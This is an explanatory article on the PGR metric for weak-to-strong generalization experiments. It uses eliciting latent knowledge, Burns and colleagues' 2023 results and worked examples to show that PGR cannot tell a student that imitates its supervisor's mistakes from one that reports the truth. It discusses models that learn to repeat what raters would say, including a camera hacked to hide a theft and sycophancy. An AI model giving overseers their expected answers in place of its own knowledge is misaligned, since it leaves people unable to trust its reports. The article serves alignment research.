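# Performance gap recovered, and whether it shows that a student model learned the truth or its supervisor

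## Two things a student can learn from flawed labels, and the score used to judge it

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for machine-learning experiments in which a strong model, called the student, learns a task from a weaker model's answers. The weaker model, called the weak supervisor, gets some of those answers wrong. Researchers compare the student with a copy of the same model trained on correct answers. PGR is the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and that copy that the student closes. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the score in 2023, and it is still the usual one for these experiments.

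The experiments model a problem in which people are the supervisors. Developers shape AI systems largely through human judgments of their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. When a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its raters have little chance of doing so, and some of their labels will be wrong. A capable model could learn from the labels either to report what is true about the code or to predict what the rater would say about it. Both give the same answer to most questions, but they differ where the rater is mistaken, which is where people most need the model's own knowledge.

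### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this distinction with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. At its core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera goes on showing a picture of it, so that the footage still looks fine. But a predictor that gets this footage right has presumably represented the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, since it could hardly work out what a hacked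 camera will show otherwise.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out. The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a second output on the same model that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can only write reliable training answers for cases they understand, so Christiano and colleagues imagine a training set in which a weak AI runs the vault so simply that a human can see everything that happens. A reporter that learns to answer correctly on those cases may keep doing so when the plans become too complex for people to follow.

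This training could produce two quite different reporters. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, holding whatever is at that point. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's whereabouts, with values like "in the vault" and "out of the country". The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's: it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and answers accordingly. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It takes only the video and the actions, runs the inference that a person would run on seeing them, and gives that person's conclusion. (Where the supervisor is a model and not a person, "supervisor imitator"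 is the better name for the same thing.)

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center, whose *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters in two worlds with identical footage. Both reporters are asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Camera shows | What happened | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" |
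| Diamond on pedestal | A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | "Yes" | "No" |

The training set has no cases like the second row, because the people who wrote the answers could see what was going on. The two reporters give the same answer on every case in the set, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The data therefore give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

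Human mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a labeller wrote "yes" when the diamond was gone. The direct translator is penalized for correctly answering "no", while the human simulator reproduces the mistake and avoids the penalty. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside because the problem was already serious with perfect labels, but in weak-to-strong experiments the labels are normally flawed.

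Better data helps less than one might hope. If the labels came from the person operating the vault, who knows what trick is under way, instead of from a person watching the footage, a reporter that simulates the watcher would get some training cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a human who checks for every trick a human could devise would get those cases right and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. Christiano and colleagues repeatedly found such counterexamples. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It published a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals, though some of these counterexamples rest on fairly pessimistic assumptions about the world.

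In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of this worry formally. They call an agent "robustly capable" if its answers earn the highest expected reward under every shift in its circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs. The risk remains even when every label is correct. For example, a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct verdicts can match them perfectly by predicting either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two strategies give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an agent that uses either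 strategy.

The theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't settle whether a real student will imitate flawed labels, because a real student is not robustly capable in the theorem's sense. It trains briefly on limited data, and it starts from a pretrained model (one that has already learned from a great deal of text) in which the truth may be easier to find than the supervisor's particular mistakes. Whether a given student has learned to imitate its supervisor is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires a setting where someone knows the true answers.

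### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built such a setting at OpenAI by putting a small model in the human's place. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for some task, that is, continue its training on that task alone. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, some of them wrongly.
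2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This is the ceiling model.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects into yes-or-no questions. They balanced the two answers so that guessing would score 50%. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and used its predictions on the other half as the student's labels. These labels were probabilities, so they included the supervisor's confidence in each answer, such as 60% for "yes". The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues also ran the experiment on two other tasks, finding the best move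 in chess puzzles and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

A student might outperform its supervisor, even though training pushes it to match the supervisor's labels, errors included, because it may not need to learn the task at all. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to show the model which part of its knowledge people want it to report, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough for that. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling model's performance as a rough stand-in for everything the strong model knows about the task, though training the ceiling model differently would give a different figure.

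### From three accuracies to one score

Write W for the weak supervisor's accuracy on a test set, S for the student's and C for the ceiling model's, all measured against true labels. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student 800 and the ceiling model 900. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The student has closed 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 of it, so its PGR is 0.5. A student no more accurate than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. Scores can also fall outside that range. For example, a student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

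A second quantity, agreement (G), is the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose the 800 questions the student gets right in the example include 660 of the 700 that the supervisor gets right and 140 of the 300 that the supervisor gets wrong. The two models agree on the 660 questions both get right and the 160 both get wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So G = (660 + 160) / 1,000 = 0.82.

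PGR depends only on the three totals, not on this detail. If the student agrees with its supervisor on every question, S equals W and PGR is 0. But a student can also score 0 while disagreeing with its supervisor on many test questions, as long as the number it gets right that the supervisor got wrong equals the number it gets wrong that the supervisor got right.

### The results of 2023, and what came after

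With plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but by widely varying amounts. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of the student. The largest students typically recovered about half of the gap. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Reward modelling gave the worst results, with a PGR of roughly 10%, which is a concern because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences.

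The most striking improvement came from the auxiliary confidence loss, a change to the training objective. It trains the student on a weighted mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, with the student's answer rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's answer rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, which lets the student keep an answer that its supervisor contradicts. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

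Later work on openly available models confirmed the basic effect. The research group EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was a gap to close. It calculated PGR using the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, which was too weak a result to establish a benefit at that scale. This is roughly consistent with the 2023 curves, where the confidence loss helped mainly at much wider gaps between supervisor and student.

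The set-up and formula have hardly changed since; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, restates both unchanged. Scores have risen considerably. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small open models and a team of AI agents reached 0.97, though the agents' best method brought no significant gain when Anthropic tried it at production scale. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi filtered the supervisor's labels before training, using a small network that estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. On general-knowledge questions, the resulting students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight pairings, and better in one. The paper's "Recovery" percentages look like PGR but use the student's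 accuracy before training as the baseline, whereas PGR uses the supervisor's accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Imitation and the human simulator

Burns and colleagues connect this to the vault problem themselves. They warn that a strong model might learn to predict how the supervisor would classify each example, and they identify this with the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues, in which human supervision leads to models "learning to imitate what a human would say". They also expect plain fine-tuning to produce this result if training goes on long enough. With unlimited data, fitting the supervisor's labels should give a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

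Their own experiments showed signs of this. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy against true labels often rose at first, then began to fall before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. The student probably learned the task first and then the supervisor's errors. This was not ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires true labels. Measurements of agreement between student and supervisor also suggested that the student copied some errors.

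So the student seems to succeed partly because it does not fully fit its teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the explanations that theorists have offered for why students do not merely imitate: the student can represent more than its teacher, trains under heavier constraints, or stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. It also cites large studies of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

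The kind of error also matters. A student can learn to predict a supervisor's errors if they are systematic, but not if they are random. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If raters reward agreement with their own views, "agree with the rater" is a simple rule that accounts for many labels, and the student will tend to learn it.

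The 2023 experiments may understate how easily a student can learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that nothing in particular would have taught their large models how small models go wrong. Future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. They could therefore imitate human supervisors much more easily than a GPT-4 model could imitate a small one.

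A perfect copy of the supervisor scores 0, and a student that reports all the ceiling model knows scores 1. Most published scores fall somewhere in between. The student in the example, with 800 correct answers and a PGR of 0.5, might be a direct translator that is still rather bad at the task. It might be a supervisor imitator that imitates badly and gets the right answer whenever its supervisor's mistake was too hard to predict. Or it might translate on some questions and imitate on the rest. What does a score of 0.5 show about whether the student has learned direct translation or imitation?

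## What score a known imitator and a known truth-teller receive

One way to interpret a PGR of 0.5 is to calculate the scores that two known kinds of student would get. An imitator only predicts its supervisor, while a truth-teller only reports what it believes. Their ranges of scores overlap widely, and an imitator can outscore a truth-teller, so PGR doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

### Corrections and spoiled answers

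PGR depends on the student's overall accuracy, S, which combines its results on two groups of test points. Write R for the student's accuracy on the points where the supervisor is right, and E, the supervisor-error accuracy, for its accuracy on the points where the supervisor is wrong. The supervisor is right on a share W of the test set and wrong on the remaining 1 − W, so

$$S = W \cdot R + (1 - W) \cdot E$$

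Putting this into the formula for PGR and collecting terms gives

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{W \cdot R + (1 - W) \cdot E - W}{C - W} = \frac{(1 - W) \cdot E - W \cdot (1 - R)}{C - W}$$

In the last numerator, (1 − W)·E is the share of the test set on which the student corrects its supervisor, and W·(1 − R) is the share on which the student gets wrong an answer that the supervisor had right. PGR is therefore the first share minus the second, divided by the gap in accuracy between supervisor and ceiling.

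The student in the earlier 1,000-question example got right 660 of the 700 questions the supervisor got right (R = 0.94) and 140 of the 300 the supervisor got wrong (E = 0.47). It gained 140 correct answers and lost 40, a net gain of 100 questions out of a gap of 200.

### What a positive score establishes

A student can't spoil fewer than zero answers. Its corrections must therefore cover at least the whole net gain, which is PGR·(C − W). Dividing by the share of points the supervisor gets wrong gives a lower bound on E, as long as the ceiling model is better than the supervisor:

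$$E \geq \frac{\text{PGR} \cdot (C - W)}{1 - W}$$

In the 1,000-question example, the bound is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The true value of E is higher because the student's corrections also offset the 40 answers it spoiled.

A positive PGR rules out exact copying, because the student must have correctly answered some questions that its supervisor got wrong. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a positive score on such questions also means that the student was right in more than half of their disagreements. Random departures from the supervisor's answers wouldn't normally achieve this, because a useful supervisor is right more than half the time.

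The bound can be weak, and a higher PGR doesn't always mean a stronger one. PGR·(C − W) equals S − W, so the ceiling cancels out and only the net gain in accuracy matters. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test images right. The students were simple classifiers on top of two vision models that had learned from images without any labels. With the model called ResNet-50, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. With ViT-B/8, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The 58% PGR guarantees only that the student corrected at least 9.4% of AlexNet's errors (4.1 points out of 43.4), while the 42% PGR guarantees at least 17.5%.

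### Different students with the same score

Suppose now that the supervisor gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and the ceiling model 90%, so W = 0.60 and C = 0.90. Here are four students that could come out of training:

| Student | R | E | S | PGR | Agreement (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Clumsy | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
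| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The cautious student corrects 180 of the supervisor's errors but gets 30 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. The independent student corrects 270 errors but gets 120 such questions wrong. Both students answer 150 more questions correctly than the supervisor, so both have a PGR of 0.5, even though someone who wanted a model to catch the supervisor's mistakes would much prefer the independent student, which catches 90 more of them.

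More extreme cases than these two are possible. With the same W and C, a student that scores 0.5 could have any E from 0.375, where it spoils no right answers, to 1, where it corrects all 400 errors but spoils 250 right answers.

The clumsy student corrects 180 of the supervisor's errors, as many as the cautious one, but it also gets 180 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. It therefore scores 0, like an exact copy, even though it disagrees with the supervisor on 360 of the 1,000 questions. It may be trying to report the truth and failing, or it may have learned something unrelated to either the truth or the supervisor. So a PGR of zero doesn't prove that a student is imitating its supervisor, nor does a positive PGR rule it out.

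### A pure imitator that scores 0.86

The cautious and independent students are described only by pairs of numbers, so either could be an imitator or a truth-teller. We need to specify how the supervisor makes mistakes to work out what an imitator can score.

In a hypothetical test, a human rater answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether pieces of code work. The rater is able to answer 9,000 of them correctly, but is tired and careless and gets one in three wrong, which makes 6,000 right answers and 3,000 haphazard errors. The other 1,000 questions are about code with a kind of flaw that the rater doesn't know exists, so the rater wrongly says that all of this code works, making 1,000 systematic errors.

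A student trains on a large number of labels from this rater and learns to predict them as well as anyone could. It can't predict the slips, because nothing about a question indicates whether the rater will slip on it. Its best guess for each of the 9,000 questions is the answer the rater usually gives to questions of that kind, which is the right one. On the remaining 1,000 the rater's usual answer is "it works", so the student gives that answer too. The student gets 9,000 questions right. If the ceiling model's accuracy is 0.95, then

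$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.95 - 0.60} \approx 0.86$$

A score of 0.86 is excellent by most standards in this field, but this student only imitates its supervisor. It is what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator.

Now compare a direct translator that knows the right answer to 90% of the questions in every group and reports what it knows:

| Test points | Number | Imitator gets right | Translator gets right |
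|---|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Rater slips haphazardly | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Rater errs systematically | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The translator's PGR is also 0.86. If it knew the answers to only 85% of the questions, its PGR would be 0.71, and a researcher who chose the student with the higher score would pick the imitator.

PGR averages over all of the supervisor's errors, but some are far easier to correct than others. Asking the rater each question many times and taking the majority answer would correct the 3,000 slips without a student or any knowledge that the rater lacks. It would not correct the 1,000 systematic errors, because the rater would give the same wrong answer again. Those errors are the reason for wanting a model's own knowledge, but they make up only a quarter of the errors in this example, so a student can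 correct none of them and still close most of the gap.

For an imitator of this kind, PGR is the share of test points on which the supervisor makes haphazard errors, divided by C − W. If all 4,000 errors were systematic, the imitator would score 0. If 500 were systematic, it would score exactly 1, and if none were, it would score 1.14, which is better than the ceiling model. The student's strategy is the same in all of these cases and only the supervisor changes, so PGR here measures how many of the supervisor's errors are haphazard.

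Knowing E would help only a little. E is 0.75 for the imitator and 0.90 for the translator, but a translator that knew somewhat less would also have an E of 0.75. Splitting the test set by whether the supervisor was right gives a more informative number than PGR, but telling an imitator from a translator requires a test on the systematic errors alone.

The example also qualifies the prediction by Burns and colleagues that unlimited training data would bring PGR down to zero. The prediction is right for a supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question, as a fine-tuned model normally does. But a person's answers vary, and with unlimited data from a person, the student would converge on that person's usual answer, which can be much more accurate than the individual labels.

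### Clinicians and the equations that beat them

Psychologists have known for more than half a century that a model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. To distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones, the clinicians rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the patient's 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

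Goldberg then checked both the clinicians and their equations against the diagnoses. Of the 29 equations, 25 correlated better with the diagnoses than the judgments of the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg built the equations on a tenth of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the equations still did better in 72% of the comparisons, so their advantage wasn't just a result of testing them on the cases used to build them.

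The improvement was usually small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The best possible linear equation, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached 0.46. Treating these correlations like accuracies gives the typical equation a PGR of about 0.17. The most accurate equation reached 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the clinician whose ratings it was fitted to, which is a PGR of roughly 0.7. None of these equations could have been a direct translator, because an equation with 11 weights, fitted to one person's ratings, has no beliefs about psychosis to report.

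Goldberg attributed the improvement to the clinicians' inconsistency. People get bored, tired and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas an equation always gives it the same rating. A further comparison supports this explanation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians cancels out most of their individual slips, so an equation fitted to the average should improve on it very little. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses and the equation fitted to them at 0.33, so the equation no longer had an advantage.

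Modeling the judges should not remove their systematic errors. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, a model of their judgments will reproduce it.

Goldberg's result has held up reasonably well in other fields. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks, including medical diagnosis, business forecasts and weather prediction. The equations were more accurate than the people they imitated in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.03 for expert judges and 0.12 for novices. An imitator with a PGR of 0.86 therefore needs a supervisor who slips much more than these experts seem to have. The rater in the example, who slips on a third of the questions within their competence, is an extreme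 case, but the typical equation shows that milder inconsistency is enough for a clearly positive score.

Noise can arguably help with systematic errors as well. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents an economic model in which algorithms trained on human decisions can remove human biases if the decisions are noisy enough, and otherwise preserve them or make them worse. Inconsistent decisions act like small experiments. If an employer who normally rejects some kind of applicant occasionally hires one on a whim, the data can reveal that the usual policy was a mistake. But this only works if the data include how the decisions turned out, and a student trained on labels alone doesn't have that information.

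### Errors that one student can predict and another cannot

The supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments are models, which don't get tired. Their errors are in principle systematic, in the sense that the question determines the error. But a student can imitate only the errors it can predict, and this depends on the student as much as on the supervisor. An imitator could therefore still do much better than its supervisor if it can't predict many of the supervisor's errors.

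Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out mathematically for a simple type of student that learns linearly from a fixed set of features. In the basic case, the student keeps whatever part of the supervisor's labels its features can express, including any errors, and loses the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in whether the student's features can express the supervisors' largest errors. The student's own error is 3 when its features can't express those errors and 6 when they can.

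A student like this fits the labels as closely as its features allow, so when it beats its supervisor, it does so because it failed to imitate the supervisor fully. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derive a related condition in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*: students outperform their teachers when they can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. A shortage of data can have a similar effect. In the linear models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student trained on only a limited number of labelled examples cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, even if the two are models of the same kind.

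The length of training also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small neural network learning from a simpler one. When data were abundant, the student corrected its teacher's labels early on, but further training could then make the student worse, the same rise and fall as in the 2023 experiments.

When the supervisor is a model, a high PGR therefore has two possible explanations. The student may be able to predict the supervisor's errors but report the truth anyway, or it may be unable to predict them. The score is the same either way, but the difference would matter with a more capable student, which might predict errors that this one couldn't.

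### Experiments with known errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that the pattern of errors mattered as much as their number, and tested this in an appendix to their 2023 paper by controlling the errors. These experiments are close to an ideal test of PGR because the researchers knew how the errors arose, so we can check whether the score would have identified the reporter for someone who didn't know.

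The first experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Burns and colleagues ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations for each question as a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first part of the list. The student was a probe that could use that part and more, so it could in principle copy the supervisor exactly, including its errors, by giving the extra numbers no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the students.

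The students hardly improved on their supervisors, so PGR was low. They also agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had copied many of the errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights. The low PGR correctly suggested imitation, but a student that had learned poorly would also have had a low PGR, so the agreement figures were needed to confirm it.

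Next, Burns and colleagues flipped some of the true labels at random, which made the errors unpredictable, until the labels were exactly as accurate as those of the earlier supervisors. The students now did substantially better than their labels, so PGR was clearly positive. This agrees with theory. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, cites the general result that label noise unrelated to the input leaves the best solution unchanged even at substantial noise rates, whereas errors that coincide with the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes.

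But a high PGR in this experiment doesn't show whether the student is reporting the truth or predicting labels. If the flips are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, the most likely label for any question is the true one, so both kinds of student would give the same answer to every question. The same would happen in the 10,000-question example if the rater made slips but no systematic errors.

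The third experiment combined the other two and comes closest to that example. Burns and colleagues took a supervisor probe that used the first 300 numbers, which the student could simulate perfectly, and randomly flipped various amounts of its labels. The student, which could use the full list, recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise and went no further, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

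Suppose that the original supervisor is right 80% of the time and that one label in five is then flipped. The noisy labels are right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that recovers the original supervisor has an accuracy of 0.80. With a ceiling of 0.90, its PGR is 0.12 / 0.22, or about 0.55, if W is the accuracy of the noisy labels, and 0 if W is the accuracy of the original supervisor. The higher score would look like respectable weak-to-strong generalization, even though the student has learned to imitate the supervisor behind the labels.

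Adding random noise to the labels doesn't make a student more truthful, either. Burns and colleagues tried this with ordinary weak supervisors in a separate attempt to improve their methods. The students became worse at simulating the labels, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve.

**Six error patterns at equal accuracy.** For a broader comparison, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each of their language datasets. All the sets had the same number of errors as the real weak supervisor's labels, but in different places:

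| Which labels were wrong | What a student could use to predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the small model got wrong | Knowledge of how small models fail |
| A random selection | Nothing |
| Those for the longest questions | The length of the question |
| Those for the shortest questions | The length of the question |
| Those the ceiling model was least confident about | The student's own uncertainty |
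| Those the ceiling model was most confidently right about | The student's own confidence |

W was the same in all six cases, and so was C, because the ceiling model is never trained on the supervisor's labels. PGR still varied greatly, and so did the course of training. With the small model's real errors, the student often learned the errors only late in training, as in the main experiments. When the labels for the longest questions were wrong, it learned the errors much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

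What a given PGR means in this experiment depends on the pattern of the supervisor's errors, which varies by row of the table. When the errors are all on the longest questions, a perfect imitator scores 0, so a high score is good evidence that the student hasn't learned to imitate the error. When the errors are random, a perfect imitator scores as well as a truth-teller, so a high score doesn't distinguish between them. Burns and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they chose the errors, but with human supervisors, nobody has a list of which errors are systematic. The researchers caution that it is trivial to choose error patterns from which students generalize well, and that random noise is very unlike the errors people will make.

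**The supervisor's answer in the prompt.** In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to the end of every question saying whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct or incorrect, then asked for the student's own opinion. The student could imitate the supervisor on every label just by reading one word.

With ordinary fine-tuning, PGR averaged 0.002 ± 0.003 across tasks, compared with around 0.2 on the original versions. With the auxiliary confidence loss, it averaged 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with around 0.8. A student could also score near zero by correcting some of its supervisor's errors and getting as many of its supervisor's correct answers wrong. But the two are unlikely to cancel so precisely on task after task, so the result for ordinary fine-tuning is strong evidence of copying. The result for the confidence loss is harder to interpret, because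 PGR still improved on several tasks, which means some students didn't simply copy despite the low average.

The added sentence made the supervisor's answer much easier to find without removing anything the student knew about the questions. EleutherAI suggests thinking about this in terms of evidence and prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but a pretrained student starts with a stronger leaning towards the truth. The student can learn either one, depending on how strong that leaning is and how hard the supervisor is to predict. The usual score of 0.8 with the confidence loss comes from students for which a small model's mistakes were hard to predict, and nearly all of that score disappeared when Burns and colleagues removed the difficulty.

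## Choosing the ceiling, the baseline and the size of the test

A better-trained ceiling model can also lower PGR, which makes the student look worse even though its answers haven't changed. Suppose the supervisor has an accuracy of 0.60 and the student 0.75. If the ceiling model's accuracy is 0.80, PGR is 0.75. PGR falls to 0.50 if the ceiling model reaches 0.90, and to 0.43 if it reaches 0.95.

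### How far the score moves

Two derivatives give the size of the effect for small changes:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial C} = -\frac{\text{PGR}}{C - W} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial W} = -\frac{1 - \text{PGR}}{C - W}$$

With W = 0.60, S = 0.75 and C = 0.90, the derivatives of PGR with respect to C and W are both −1.67, so raising the accuracy of either the ceiling model or the supervisor by one percentage point lowers PGR by about 1.7 points. PGR is more sensitive to the ceiling when the score is above 0.5, and to the baseline when it is below. Both effects grow as the gap between supervisor and ceiling narrows. If the supervisor is at 0.88, the student at 0.89 and the ceiling at 0.90, raising the ceiling by one point lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.33.

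This matters when researchers compare PGR across different pairs of models or against a fixed standard such as 0.5. It doesn't affect comparisons between students that share a supervisor, a ceiling model and a test set, because PGR then rises linearly with S and ranks the students exactly as their accuracy does.

In the AlexNet experiment by Burns and colleagues, the ViT-B/8 student gained more accuracy than the ResNet-50 student (7.6 points against 4.1) but had the lower PGR, entirely because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher. With the ceilings swapped, the ViT-B/8 student would have scored 107% and the ResNet-50 student 22%. Someone who wants correct labels for images should prefer the ViT-B/8 student. PGR is relevant to measuring how much of a model's ability the labels brought out, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of that ability.

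### Which ceiling

The ceiling depends heavily on how researchers draw out what the strong model knows. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the strong model's activations with true labels and averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. If a supervisor scored 62% and its student 70%, the PGR would be 0.8 with the first ceiling and 0.4 with the second.

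A sensible rule is to train the ceiling model exactly as the student was trained, except for the labels. The distance between S and C then measures how much performance is lost to the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues followed this rule in their reward-modelling experiments when they added a step called generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the chatbot conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This improved the student, but it also improved a model trained on true preferences, so they gave the ceiling model the same step. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. With the old ceiling, the score would have reflected an improvement that came partly from training on more chatbot text, not just from the supervisor's labels. The supervisor had not had the extra step, so they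 repeated the experiment with one that had, and PGR improved again.

The rule doesn't specify how many true labels the ceiling model should get. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained it on the same questions as the student. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, added the true labels that had trained the supervisor. The larger set is defensible because some of the information in those labels reaches the student through the supervisor. But the ceiling model then has more data than the student as well as better labels, and either difference could cause the student's shortfall.

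A different ceiling makes sense for comparing two training methods. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the PGR formula under the name "Reasoning Gap Recovered". The student is a strong model trained on a weaker model's written reasoning, and the ceiling is the same strong model after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and takes far more computing power. A score of 1 means that training on the weaker model's reasoning worked as well as reinforcement learning. This is useful for planning a budget, but it doesn't measure how much of the student's knowledge appears in its answers.

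The choice of test data raises a similar problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, reports the distance to the ceiling in percentage points instead of PGR. On the kind of data they had trained on, students using the study's best method were on average 0.11 points more accurate than strong models trained on true labels. On unfamiliar kinds of data, they were 5.45 points less accurate than strong models trained on true labels for those data. The study splits this 5.45-point gap into the loss that even a model trained on true labels has on unfamiliar data and the additional loss from weak labels. Only the additional loss bears on what the student learned from its supervisor, and isolating it requires a ceiling model trained on the original kind of data and tested on the new kind.

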